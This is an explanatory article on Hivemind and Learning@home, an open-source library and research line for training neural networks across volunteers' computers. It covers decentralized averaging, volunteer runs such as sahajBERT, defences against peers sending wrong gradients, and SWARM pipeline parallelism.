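# Hivemind and Learning@home: training neural networks across the internet on computers that nobody owns together

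## What Hivemind is and the problem it was built to solve

Hivemind is an open-source library for training one neural network on many computers that exchange data over the ordinary internet. It extends PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write neural networks. According to the developers' project description, reproduced in GitPedia's *Hivemind*, its purpose is to train a single large model on hundreds of machines that universities, companies and volunteers contribute. These computers, called peers, may differ widely in speed and may join or leave at any time. No organisation has to own them all, and no central server directs them.

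The library grew out of *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020), a paper on volunteer computing by Max Ryabinin, then at the Russian internet company Yandex and HSE University in Moscow, and Anton Gusev, an independent researcher. It proposed a training method called Learning@home in response to the high cost of training large models. Ryabinin and Gusev estimated that the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, cost more than $250 million. Outside estimates put a single training run at $4.6 million to $12 million. Ryabinin and Gusev warned that if models kept growing this way, only laboratories with massive budgets could do competitive research. They wanted researchers with promising ideas but little money to be able to train models on volunteers' computers instead.

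Ryabinin and Gusev compared the cluster with a hundred thousand desktop computers at $2,500 each, which would also cost $250 million but have far more raw computing power. Popular desktops at that price contained a graphics processor (GPU) 50–80% as fast at deep learning as the V100, the data-center chip of the time. Even 10,000 of them, on the paper's rough estimate, would have 8 to 15 times the throughput of a server pod with 512 V100s. This comparison leaves out the electricity, which the volunteers would pay for, and the network between the machines. Ryabinin and Gusev acknowledged that conventional training methods cannot use the desktops' power efficiently, because the desktops cannot exchange data fast enough.

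They therefore listed the conditions a workable method would have to handle. The pool consists of a thousand to a million unequal PCs, each with 2–12 GB of GPU memory. Connections carry 100 Mbit/s in each direction, with a latency (the delay before a message arrives) of 20–250 milliseconds and a packet loss of 0.33%. Between 5% and 20% of the machines fail at least once a day. In a pool of 10,000, one fails about every three minutes at best and every 45 seconds at worst.

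### Volunteer computing and its limits

People have lent idle computers to research since 1996, when the first such project began searching for large prime numbers. SETI@home, which scanned radio-telescope recordings for signs of intelligent life, and Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins, came a few years later and each drew several hundred thousand volunteers. In January 2019 Folding@home reported 146,091 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second), almost exactly the speed of Summit, the fastest supercomputer that year. According to *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021), more than 700,000 volunteers brought the project to 2.43 million teraflops in April 2020 for research on COVID-19.

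Such projects can use slow connections because their work splits into independent jobs. A Folding@home job, for example, simulates a protein for a set number of frames. The volunteer's computer fetches the job, works on it alone and contacts the project's server again only to hand in the result. No job has to wait for another running at the same time. If a computer stops responding, the server can give its job to a different one, and organisers who distrust a result can have two computers do the same job and compare the results.

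Training a network can't be split up this way, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. At each step a computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error and calculates the gradient, which is the list of adjustments, one for each parameter, that would reduce the error on that batch. It then applies those adjustments. Volunteers can share the work within a step, but they have to combine their results before any of them can start the next one.

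Most earlier attempts to bring volunteers into machine learning avoided this difficulty. For Leela Chess Zero, volunteers' computers played huge numbers of chess games to generate training data, while a central server trained the network. In MLC@Home, participants trained many small, unrelated models. A few projects did train one shared model, but they sent every update through a parameter server, a central machine that stores the parameters and applies the gradients the others send. That machine's network connection then limits the speed of the whole project.

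### Ways of dividing one training run

The most common way to share a step is data parallelism. Every peer holds the whole model, works on different examples and shares its gradients. If peer *i* obtains the average gradient g<sub>i</sub> over n<sub>i</sub> examples, the gradient for the group is the weighted average

g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … ).

Apart from rounding, this equals the gradient that one large computer would calculate on the whole batch. Splitting the batch therefore doesn't change what the model learns, and a fast peer can process more examples than a slow one.

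Peers compute the average without a parameter server by running an all-reduce, a procedure that averages the vectors held by a group of computers and gives each computer the result. In a common version, *n* peers each split their gradient into *n* slices, and each peer is assigned one slice to average. Every peer sends each slice of its gradient to the peer assigned to it. That peer averages the slices it receives and sends the result back to everyone. All the machines carry the same amount of traffic, which suits a group of equal computers with equal connections.

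The obstacle is the amount of data. The gradient of a model with a billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number, takes up 2 GB. Sending it once takes 160 seconds over a 100 Mbit/s link and about 0.6 seconds over a 25 Gbit/s link, which the fast cloud machines in Diskin and colleagues' experiments had. A full all-reduce requires each peer to send more than this, because it sends almost all of its own gradient to the others and then sends them the slice it has averaged. With 16 peers, each has to upload 3.75 GB, which takes five minutes at 100 Mbit/s. At that rate, averaging alone would take nearly a year in a run of 100,000 steps.

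Peers can halve the time they spend sending numbers by using 8 bits for each instead of 16. They can also average less often. With a very large batch per step, they compute for a long time between exchanges, so five minutes of communication matters much less. Diskin and colleagues chose this second approach, which remains the default way to use the library.

Data parallelism is also limited by memory. A billion parameters at 16 bits take up 2 GB, and their gradients take up another 2 GB. Adam, the most widely used rule for turning gradients into updates, keeps two more numbers per parameter, or 8 GB at 32 bits. The total is 12 GB, which fills the best GPU in Ryabinin and Gusev's scenario before the network processes any examples.

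Pipeline parallelism removes this limit. Each peer holds some consecutive layers of the network and sends its activations (the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next) to the peer with the following layers. The last peer computes the error, and the gradients travel back along the chain. The model can be as large as the combined memory of all the peers. But every batch crosses every link twice, so delays add up, and if one peer in the chain switches off, training stops.

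Ryabinin and Gusev also considered asynchronous training, in which workers send gradients to a parameter server without waiting for each other, so slow machines don't hold up fast ones. However, the gradients are stale when they arrive, because other workers have already changed the parameters used to calculate them.

### The difference from federated learning

Federated learning is an established technique that also trains one model on many people's devices, and readers who know it may mistake Hivemind for a version of it. In federated learning, the data are private, such as messages on phones, and must stay on the devices. Each device trains a local copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the change in the parameters. Encryption can ensure that the server reads only the average change over several devices, not any individual contribution.

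This protection slows training down. According to Ryabinin and Gusev, secure averaging traffic grows with the square of the number of devices. Diskin and colleagues add that federated methods often leave most of the available computing power unused. The data also cause problems because one person's messages do not resemble another's, so each device learns from a skewed sample.

Hivemind's users, by contrast, have public data, such as Wikipedia, but lack hardware. Any peer may read any example, so Diskin and colleagues had each peer download pieces of a common dataset in its own random order and shuffle them, which gives every peer a fair sample of the whole. The tradeoff is that the library does not hide the training data from participants.

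Ryabinin and Gusev summed up the existing methods in a table of qualitative ratings, with the properties they wanted in the last row.

| Method | Model must fit in | Throughput | Scalability | Survives failures | Peers can join midway | Bandwidth needed | Latency it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallel | one worker | high | medium | yes | yes | high | low |
| Asynchronous | one worker | high | high | of workers only | yes | medium | any |
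| Pipeline (model parallel) | whole system | medium | low | no | no | high | low |
| Federated | one worker | low | high | of workers only | yes | low | any |
| Desired | whole system | high | high | yes | yes | low | any |

Learning@home proposed spreading a layer of many small expert sub-networks over the volunteers' machines, so that no machine has to hold the whole model. The part of the Hivemind library that coordinates ordinary training today meets this goal less completely, because it is data-parallel and the model still has to fit on each peer.

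### A directory without a central server

Peers have to find one another before they can average anything, and a fixed list of addresses would soon be out of date because machines join and leave all day. Hivemind solves this with a distributed hash table (DHT), a lookup table that its users store jointly. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent also use DHTs. In a network of N computers, each needs the addresses of only about log N others and can find any entry with about log N requests.

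Hivemind's table follows Kademlia, a design from 2002. Every peer draws a random identifier, a long string of bits. A hash function turns each entry's name, its key, into a string of the same length, and the peers whose identifiers are closest to that string store the entry. The distance between two strings is their bitwise difference (XOR), read as a number. For example, 1011 is at distance 1 from 1010, 1110 is at distance 4 and 0010 is at distance 8. A peer that wants an entry asks the closest peers it knows, and they reply with the entry or with the addresses of peers that are closer still. Each round typically at least halves the number of candidates, so a search among a million peers takes about 20 requests.

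Ryabinin and Gusev measured something close to this growth on cloud machines in three regions. Finding the four best experts for an input, which involves several lookups, took 317 milliseconds with 100 nodes in the table, 528 with 1,000 and 764 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase added a little over 200 milliseconds.

The table holds only small, short-lived records of who is online, how many examples each peer has processed, and which peers are looking for partners. Gradients never pass through it. According to the Hivemind reference pages, every entry has an expiry time. When two versions conflict, peers keep the one that expires later. They may delete expired entries, so a crashed peer's entries soon disappear automatically. By default, five peers store each entry. If a peer fails to answer, other peers leave it out of searches for five seconds, and this interval doubles each time it fails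 again.

Hivemind has no central server, but somebody still has to run computers that newcomers can connect to. A newcomer needs the address of at least one peer already in the network, and the Hivemind tutorial recommends using computers with public addresses that are always online. Diskin and colleagues ran a few such "backbone" peers in their experiments. These can be cheap servers without a GPU, and training continues as long as one of them is reachable.

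### One training step

A user connects these parts by wrapping a normal PyTorch optimizer, the component that turns gradients into new parameters, in the library's `hivemind.Optimizer` class. The rest of the training program hardly changes. In the Hivemind documentation's sample program, which trains the language model ALBERT, each computer processes 4 examples at a time toward a group target of 4,096.

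Suppose 32 equally fast peers take part and a new one arrives. It contacts a known address, joins the DHT and looks up the run by name. Its copy of the network is untrained, so it downloads the current parameters and optimizer data from another peer. Then it calculates gradients on 4 examples at a time. Each call to the optimizer adds these gradients to the peer's running total and reports its progress to the others through the DHT, rather than changing the parameters as it would in an ordinary program.

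Once the group has processed 4,096 examples, roughly 124 per peer, the peers stop accumulating gradients and look for partners. This matchmaking lasts up to 15 seconds by default. The peers then average these gradients by all-reduce, and each passes the result to its own PyTorch optimizer. They started from the same parameters and apply the same average, so they end with the same parameters. The documentation calls the interval between two synchronisations an "epoch", a word PyTorch users normally use for a full pass over the data.

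Fixing the total batch size rather than each peer's share allows the same training settings to work as peers join and leave. If the number of peers doubles, the group reaches 4,096 in half the time and averages twice as often, but each update has the same statistical properties, so nobody has to retune the learning rate. In practice, the batch can overshoot by up to a tenth because gradients keep arriving in the last second. Adding peers eventually stops helping because it shortens the computation but not the averaging.

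Failures can interrupt the exchange at any point. If averaging takes longer than a set limit, 60 seconds by default, the peer cancels it and may proceed with its own gradients. Its parameters then drift from those of the others, so peers also average the parameters themselves at regular intervals. A peer that has fallen behind downloads the latest state and continues. The 60-second default suits a fairly small model or a fast link. The documentation's rule of thumb is to set the limit to twice the actual averaging time, which gives ten minutes for the billion-parameter example above, where averaging takes five. A higher limit also means a longer wait when the network has failed.

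Users can make training faster but less exact. The default settings reproduce ordinary synchronous training, but peers can instead average in the background while they calculate the next gradients, which means working with parameters one round out of date. In the least synchronized mode, peers update their own copies of the parameters at every local step and average them from time to time. Hivemind's *Quick Start* uses this mode to train a small image classifier with two peers on one computer. Other options compress the data in transit, move the optimizer's numbers from the GPU to ordinary memory, or let a machine without a GPU help with the averaging.

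### People, institutions and releases

Ryabinin remained central to the project after 2020. The library's official citation lists ten authors, beginning with Ryabinin, Alexander Borzunov, Michael Diskin and Gusev. Gennady Pekhimenko, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and Eduard Gorbunov joined for Moshpit SGD, a method for averaging with unreliable peers. Tim Dettmers joined for SWARM and Petals, which split large models between peers. Most of the core group belonged to Yandex, HSE University or both. Five co-authors of the 2021 paper on the volunteer training of sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, came from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of open models.

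According to AI Engineer's *Max Ryabinin*, Ryabinin also chaired, in 2021 and 2022, the engineering and scaling group of BigScience, the international collaboration that built the multilingual language model BLOOM. He finished a doctorate on decentralized deep learning at HSE in 2023 and is now vice president of model shaping at Together AI, which sells computing and training services for open models. Diskin's homepage, *Michael Diskin*, lists him as head of language-model research and development at Wildberries, a Russian online retailer.

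The developers opened the code repository in February 2020 and rebuilt much of the library over the following releases. According to Hivemind's *Releases*, versions 0.9.8 to 0.10.0 moved the DHT and the averaging onto libp2p, a networking library that helps computers behind home routers reach each other. Version 1.0.0 introduced the current optimizer and included fixes from a public training demonstration at the NeurIPS 2021 conference. Version 1.1.0 added PowerSGD, which compresses gradients by sending smaller matrices whose product approximates the original.

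Since then, releases have mostly fixed bugs and added compatibility with newer versions of PyTorch and Python. Version 1.1.12, released on 3 January 2026 according to PyPI's *Release files for hivemind 1.1.12* (2026), provides ready-made builds for Linux and macOS. It was still the latest release in June 2026, according to GitPedia. The project description places Hivemind "at the active development stage", which somewhat overstates its recent activity. As of April 2026, the last change to the code had been made on 11 January, according to PT-Edge, a site that tracks software repositories.

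## Averaging gradients across unreliable and untrusted computers

An ordinary all-reduce works only if every peer in the group finishes its part. Each peer averages one slice of the gradient for everyone, so if one drops out, the others never receive that averaged slice and have to wait or start again. This rarely happens among a few servers in a data center. But if 512 peers each have a 0.5% chance of failing during a round, the chance that all of them finish is 0.995<sup>512</sup>, or about 8%. In trials with several hundred volunteers, Diskin and colleagues found that in most training steps at least one participant had network problems.

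Gossip averaging, an older alternative, avoids the stall. Each peer averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours, and the values spread through the network over many rounds. A crash affects only the crashed peer's neighbours. However, the values spread slowly unless each peer has many neighbours, and each added neighbour increases the traffic.

### Averaging in small groups

*Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. In its procedure, Moshpit All-Reduce, peers form small groups, run an all-reduce inside each group, then regroup and repeat. If a peer crashes, only its group loses that round.

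Suppose nine peers hold the numbers 1 to 9. In the first round, they form the groups 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9, and each peer replaces its number with its group's average, which is 2, 5 or 8. In the second round, each new group takes one member from each old group, so it holds 2, 5 and 8. Averaging again leaves all nine peers with 5, the exact average of the original numbers.

The peers can regroup this way without a coordinator. In a group of three, one peer averages the first slice of the vector, one the second and one the third. In the next round, all the peers that handled the same slice meet. Members of the same group handled different slices, so they cannot meet again in that round. Peers find their new partners by looking up the slice number in the DHT. With M<sup>d</sup> peers in groups of M, the exact average takes d rounds, and peers choose each group by their slice numbers from the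 previous d − 1 rounds. For example, 1,024 peers in groups of 32 need two rounds, and 512 peers in groups of 8 need three.

Crashes and uneven numbers disturb this pattern, and the result is then only approximate. To estimate how fast the error shrinks, Ryabinin and colleagues analysed a simpler version in which N peers split at random into r groups in every round. On average, each round multiplies the mean squared distance from the true average by

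(r − 1)/N + r/N².

For 1,024 peers in 32 groups, this factor is 0.03, so each round removes about 97% of the squared error. The factor is roughly one divided by the group size and hardly depends on the total number of peers. The speed of gossip, by contrast, depends on which peers are neighbours.

Ryabinin and colleagues also simulated 1,024 peers, each starting with a random number, and counted the rounds needed to bring the mean squared error down to one billionth. PushSum in the table is a gossip method, and 50 rounds appears to be the simulation's limit.

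| Chance that a peer fails in a round | All-reduce with restarts | PushSum | Random groups | Moshpit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 49.0 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.5% | 42.6 | 49.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 49.5 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The results for random groups fit the formula, which predicts six rounds when no peers fail. Moshpit's advantage over random groups depends on having enough peers to fill the grid. With 512 peers on a grid meant for 1,024, some groups had very few members, and Moshpit needed 8.2 rounds, while random groups needed 6.1.

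Ryabinin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 81 GPUs of several types in two data centers and an office. The machines had 1 Gbit/s connections, with random delays added to imitate a busy network. Moshpit SGD, the training method built on this averaging, was over 30% faster than the best gossip method. On 16 identical servers, it was only slightly faster than the best gossip method, but all-reduce took 1.5 times as long as Moshpit because of the delays. Inside a single server with eight GPUs, where connections are fast and reliable, Moshpit was about 25% slower than all-reduce.

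The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model with 18 million parameters, on 66 GPUs spread over three continents. The GPUs were preemptible, meaning the provider could take them back without warning. They finished 1.5 times as fast as one server with eight V100s and reached the same final loss. Together they had almost three times the server's raw computing power, so they used it about half as efficiently. Their actual efficiency was somewhat higher, because only 30 to 66 of the GPUs were active at any moment.

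The preemptible fleet cost at most $15.43 an hour, and the server cost $24.48. This comparison favours the fleet because the server's price was for guaranteed use. In the price list that Diskin and colleagues compiled, a preemptible server with eight V100s costs about 30% of the guaranteed price. At that rate, the server would have cost about $11 to do the training that the fleet did in an hour, which is less than the fleet's maximum price.

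### Dividing the work among unequal machines

Moshpit limits the damage from crashes, but slow connections can still hold up a group. Diskin and colleagues addressed this with DeDLOC (Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations). As in the training step described earlier, peers together fill a large batch of fixed size, which keeps the run equivalent to training on a cluster. Overshooting that size only reduces the random noise in the average, so the usual convergence guarantees still hold.

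DeDLOC's main addition is a way to decide which peers compute gradients, which ones average them and which do both. Let peer *i* process s<sub>i</sub> examples per second, and let c<sub>i</sub> be 1 if it computes gradients and 0 if it only helps with averaging. If the batch has B examples and the model has P parameters, the number of training steps per second is

min( (s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …) / B , G / P ),

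where G is the number of averaged values per second that reach the worst-served peer. The first term is the speed of computing and the second the speed of averaging. Peers average in the background while they compute, with the one-step delay described earlier, so the slower of the two sets the pace.

The peers compute the division of work that makes this minimum as large as possible without exceeding any peer's upload or download speed. They solve this as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Here they did so about twice a minute, and it took less than 50 milliseconds each time. Every peer solves the problem itself with the same deterministic code, so they all get the same plan.

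If the machines are all alike, they average gradients with an ordinary all-reduce. If one has a far better connection than the rest, that machine acts something like a parameter server. A machine whose home router blocks incoming connections can still compute gradients and send them out, but it is given no averaging work.

Diskin and colleagues timed the averaging of ResNet-50's gradients on four sets of machines. The times are evidently in seconds.

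| Machines | All-reduce | Parameter server | DeDLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at 1 Gbit/s | 1.19 | 4.73 | 1.20 |
| 16 at 0.2 Gbit/s | 5.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 |
| All 24 of these | 5.69 | 14.1 | 2.96 |
| 16 at 0.2 Gbit/s and one at 2.5 Gbit/s | 5.3 | 3.22 | 3.18 |

DeDLOC is no faster than all-reduce when the machines are equal. On the mixed set, the slowest connections limit all-reduce, and DeDLOC takes about half as long because the faster machines do more of the averaging.

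Dividing the work better recovers only part of the speed lost to slow connections. In a test with ALBERT-large on 16 identical GPUs, switching from 25 Gbit/s connections to 50–200 Mbit/s made training about 2.5 times slower. DeDLOC's division of work then raised the speed by 47%, and adding four machines without GPUs brought the gain to over 60%. With eight more GPUs that took part half the time, the group reached 74% of the original speed, using about a quarter more GPU time.

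### Training with volunteers

Diskin and colleagues then tried DeDLOC with volunteers, who trained a language model for Bengali, which has over 230 million native speakers but had few models of its own. Thirty Bengali speakers and ten other volunteers contributed 91 devices, many of them on free cloud services. Usually 15 to 35 were active at once. The organisers added 16 rented, preemptible T4 GPUs.

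The model, sahajBERT, finished training in eight days, 1.8 times as fast as the same training on eight V100s. Step for step, the two learning curves were almost identical, which supports the claim that the method is equivalent to cluster training. The speed is weaker evidence of what volunteers can supply. In their cost comparison, Diskin and colleagues treat 16 T4s as roughly equal to eight V100s, so the rented machines alone may have provided at least half of the speed.

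They compared sahajBERT with XLM-R Large, a model for 100 languages that its developers had trained on 500 data-center GPUs. The entity score (F1, out of 100) measures how well a model finds names of people, places and organisations. The news score is the percentage of articles the model sorts into the right category.

| Model | Parameters | Entity score | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 560 million | 96.48 | 90.05 |
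| sahajBERT | 17 million | 95.45 | 91.97 |
| sahajBERT-XL | 72.5 million | 96.59 | 92.91 |

The volunteers' model was slightly worse on one task and better on the other, with about a thirty-third of the parameters. It was also unusually easy to train over the internet, because ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer and so needs a lot of computation for each number exchanged. At 2 bytes per number, its gradient takes under three seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. Even so, the average volunteer device sent and received 6.95 GB an hour, about as much as high-quality video streaming.

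Fourteen volunteers later trained the larger sahajBERT-XL in 22 days, a job that would have taken eight V100s more than three months. They used both GPUs and TPUs, Google's AI chips. Training kept failing when each kind of chip used its own 16-bit number format, so the TPUs had to switch to slower 32-bit arithmetic. In the forum post *Collaborative Training Experiment Round 2 with Yandex and HuggingFace*, the organisers asked that people with their own computers have a GPU with at least 6 GB of memory and an upload speed of at least 30 Mbit/s, even if they could join for only a couple of hours.

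None of these runs tested Moshpit. DeDLOC can split peers into Moshpit groups when failures are common, but Diskin and colleagues report that in all their experiments it was best to keep all the peers in one group. There were few participants, and serious network failures were rare.

*Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) describes a more ambitious public demonstration at NeurIPS 2021, which trained a model to generate images from text, similar to OpenAI's DALL-E. The model would have had 1.1 billion parameters, but sharing them between layers reduced the number to roughly 140 million. Peers sent most gradients as 8-bit numbers and downloaded the training images in a compressed form that needed about 18 times less bandwidth.

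Apart from the organisers, 37 volunteers contributed for at least ten minutes each. After two and a half months the run had completed about 80% of its planned 31,250 steps, or one step every four to five minutes. The model drew realistic images for some prompts. For others it got the style, textures and colors right but the shapes wrong, which Borzunov and colleagues attribute to its small size. They published sample images but no quality scores or speed comparison with a cluster, so the run is evidence that the method can keep working for months, but it provides little evidence of how efficient the method is.

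Both the Bengali run and the demonstration controlled who could join. The sahajBERT organisers kept an allowlist of Hugging Face usernames. A central server checked each volunteer's identity and issued a temporary pass, and peers ignored messages without a valid pass. This keeps strangers out, but it does not stop an approved participant from sending wrong gradients.

### Peers that send wrong gradients

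A single peer that sends wrong data can ruin a run. If three peers report 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, but a fourth reporting 1,000 raises it to 251.5. Researchers call such a peer Byzantine, whether the cause is malice or a faulty graphics card. Most earlier defences passed all gradients through a trusted server or multiplied the network traffic several times. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol that avoids both.

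It first limits the damage that a wrong gradient can do. Instead of the plain average of the gradients g<sub>i</sub>, peers compute the value x for which

Σ (g<sub>i</sub> − x) · min(1, τ / ‖g<sub>i</sub> − x‖) = 0.

Each gradient pulls the result toward itself, but with a force of at most τ. In the example above, with τ = 1, the result is 2.5 rather than 251.5. A large τ gives almost the ordinary average, and a small τ gives something closer to a median.

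Clipping alone is not enough, because attackers could still push the model slightly in the wrong direction at every step. The protocol therefore also catches and expels them:

1. A public random seed determines which examples each peer must use, so anyone can repeat its calculation.
2. Before sending its gradient, each peer publishes a hash of every slice, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The peer can't alter its gradient afterwards without detection.
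3. Peers run an all-reduce with clipped averaging. Each one also publishes a hash of the slice it has averaged.
4. The peers jointly draw a random direction that nobody could have predicted. Each publishes one number per slice, which measures its own clipped pull in that direction. If the averaging was honest, the numbers for each slice add up to zero.
5. The peers draw one or more validators at random. Each validator recalculates another peer's gradient and compares the hashes, instead of computing a new gradient of its own.
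6. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the others repeat the calculation. They ban the accused peer if its gradient was wrong, and the accuser if it was right.

A peer might also break the rules in ways that others cannot prove, for example by refusing to send data to one partner. The partner can then have that peer removed, but only by leaving as well. Each such removal eliminates at least one attacker and at most one honest peer, so an attacking minority can't become a majority this way.

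The additional messages don't grow with the size of the model. For ALBERT-large on 16 machines, clipping added less than 3% to the time per step, or less than 4% during an attack. These figures don't include the training work lost while machines act as validators.

The protocol assumes that fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine and that the list of participants can shrink but not grow. All peers must have access to the full training data so that they can check each other's gradients, which rules out federated learning on private data. Comparing hashes also requires two computers to get the same result down to the last bit. Different GPU models often round differently, so this is harder to guarantee among volunteers' computers than on the identical cloud machines used in the ALBERT tests.

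### The attack experiments

Gorbunov and colleagues first used 16 peers to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Seven of the peers followed the protocol for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. In some tests they sent the reverse of their true gradients, multiplied by 1,000. In others they trained on false labels or sent gradients 1,000 steps old.

With strong clipping and one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", in which the attackers coordinate small errors that stay within the normal variation between gradients. Guaranteeing recovery from that attack required two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. The alternative defences failed against most of the attacks, even though they had a trusted server.

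The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Random checks should take about that long, since a single validator has a 3–4% chance per step of being honest and checking a particular attacker. When no one attacked, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6%.

Gorbunov and colleagues repeated the test with ALBERT-large, again with seven attackers among 16 machines. The attacks raised the model's error sharply, but the model recovered much faster than it would have by training from scratch. In the largest test, with 31 attackers among 64 machines and four validators, the peers banned all 31 in 100 to 150 steps, and the error returned to its normal course after about 150.

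This evidence is more limited than the CIFAR-10 results. The largest test covered two types of attack, with one run of each. Gorbunov and colleagues left the coordinated attacks out of all the ALBERT tests because attackers would need an extra all-reduce at every step, which is hard to do efficiently on separate machines. The attack that had required a second validator therefore remains untested on a language model.

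### Newcomers and false identities

A fixed list of participants does not suit a volunteer project, where people come and go. If anyone can join, a banned attacker can return under a new name, or one person can pose as hundreds of peers and outvote the rest. Security researchers call using many false identities a Sybil attack.

Gorbunov and colleagues propose that new peers earn trust by computing gradients that the others check but don't use for training. Once randomly chosen validators have approved T of a peer's gradients, the peer may contribute, and a single wrong or missing gradient gets it banned.

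This makes it pointless to spread one GPU over several identities. Suppose an attacker computes honestly for identity A with probability p at each step, and for identity B the rest of the time. The expected number of identities that become trusted is

p<sup>T</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>.

With T = 10 and equal shares this is 0.002, whereas an attacker who honestly runs one identity gets one trusted peer. An attacker's influence therefore stays roughly proportional to its computing power.

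Newcomers' early work does not improve the model, which discourages people who can spare only a few hours. An attacker willing to do that work can also come back repeatedly. Gorbunov and colleagues call the scheme a heuristic and do not prove that training converges under it. All their experiments used a fixed list of peers.

Organisers of larger runs mostly kept their allowlists. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model with peers that anyone could run. According to the paper, existing internet training efforts still relied on approved contributors, and open participation had only recently been demonstrated. Defences like the one above assume that every peer holds the whole model. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a different way to check peers in pipeline parallelism, where there are no full gradients to compare.

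## Splitting a model that no single machine can hold

The averaging methods described so far work only for models that fit on every peer, which limits them to about a billion parameters on a 12 GB GPU. Hivemind's developers tried two ways around this limit. In 2020 they spread many small sub-networks over the peers, and later they gave each peer a few consecutive layers.

### Experts on a grid

Learning@home builds a network out of mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function that scores the experts for every input. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the input, and the layer's output is a weighted average of their results. Ryabinin and Gusev spread the experts across volunteers' machines, so the model can grow with the number of volunteers while the work per input stays the same.

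An ordinary gating function has one output for each expert, which becomes impractical with millions of experts that come and go. The Decentralized Mixture of Experts arranges them on a grid instead. On a two-dimensional grid, the expert f in row u₀ and column u₁ gets the score

g(x, f) = g₀(x)[u₀] + g₁(x)[u₁],

where g₀(x) lists a score for every row and g₁(x) a score for every column, given the input x. On a 100 by 100 grid, 200 outputs therefore rank 10,000 experts.

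Some cells are empty, which leaves room for experts that new volunteers bring. To find the best four experts, a peer starts with the four best rows and looks up in the DHT which columns in those rows have active experts. It then adds the column scores and keeps the four highest totals. If one of the four experts doesn't respond, the peer drops it and rescales the other weights to add to 1. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 when the second expert is missing. In this early design, peers also saved copies of the experts' parameters in the DHT so that another machine could replace one that left.

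Training is asynchronous. A peer can have hundreds of batches in progress, and each machine updates its experts whenever gradients arrive. Stale gradients do less harm than usual because different inputs tend to use different experts, so an update from one input rarely changes the parameters that another is using.

Ryabinin and Gusev tested Learning@home's speed with 224 identical blocks on four gaming GPUs, adding an artificial delay after each block. With average delays approaching 200 milliseconds, Learning@home kept nearly all its throughput, while ordinary pipeline training slowed sharply. Three cloud GPUs in the eastern US, the western US and western Europe gave similar results.

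Ryabinin and Gusev also trained a language model with 256 experts on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, with an average delay of one second and a 10% chance that an expert failed to respond. The model still learned, and did better with the failures than without them. Their explanation is that the random failures kept it from memorising its limited training data. A model with plenty of data might not benefit.

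Almost all the delays and failures in these tests were artificial, and no volunteers took part. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) later named two further drawbacks: the method supports only special architectures, and it needs connections of at least 1 Gbit/s. The 2020 paper reported traffic of 100–200 Mbit/s, about the speed of a good home connection.

### Why larger models wait less for the network

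SWARM returned to pipeline parallelism, which doesn't need experts. Ryabinin and colleagues argued that slow connections, which seem to rule this method out, become less of a problem as models grow.

Suppose a layer multiplies an n × n matrix of inputs by an n × n matrix of parameters. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the peer has to send only the n² numbers in the result. If n doubles, computing takes eight times as long and sending takes four times as long, so the peer spends half as much time sending for each second of computing. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law.

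In a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the length of the text doesn't grow with the width of the layers. Computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the width and traffic in proportion to the width, so the ratio of computation to traffic also rises roughly in proportion to the width. A GPT-3 layer is 16 times as wide as a layer of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. It needs 250 times as much arithmetic but sends only 16 times as many numbers. Data parallelism has no comparable advantage, because its traffic grows with the number of parameters.

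Ryabinin and colleagues measured what fraction of the time GPUs were busy when servers exchanged activations at 500 Mbit/s. The first three models had one layer per server. The last had three, and its servers sent activations as 8-bit numbers.

| Added round-trip latency | BERT-base (width 768) | Width 4,096 | GPT-3-sized (width 12,288) | Width 4,096, three layers, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 32.1% | 82.1% | 89.5% |
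| 100 ms | 2.78% | 14.9% | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| 200 ms | 1.53% | 10.1% | 48.5% | 59.2% |

At a latency of 100 ms, which is typical between continents, the small model's GPUs are idle almost all the time, while the GPT-3-sized layers keep them busy more than half the time. Wide layers don't solve the memory problem, however. One GPT-3-sized layer has 1.81 billion parameters, so training it at 12 bytes per parameter takes about 22 GB of GPU memory, unless the peer moves some of this data to ordinary memory.

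### Temporary pipelines

SWARM puts several peers at each stage of the pipeline and gives all peers within a stage the same layers. It chooses a new path for every microbatch, a small portion of the batch, so that one slow or failed peer doesn't delay the whole pipeline. The program that routes the data keeps a running total of each peer's processing time and sends the next microbatch to the peer with the lowest total, so a peer that works twice as fast gets twice as many. If a peer fails, another at the same stage takes over its microbatch. Each peer also keeps a queue of waiting work, so a brief network delay doesn't leave its GPU idle.

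After the peers process a full batch, those in each stage average their gradients by all-reduce and update their layers. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working peer.

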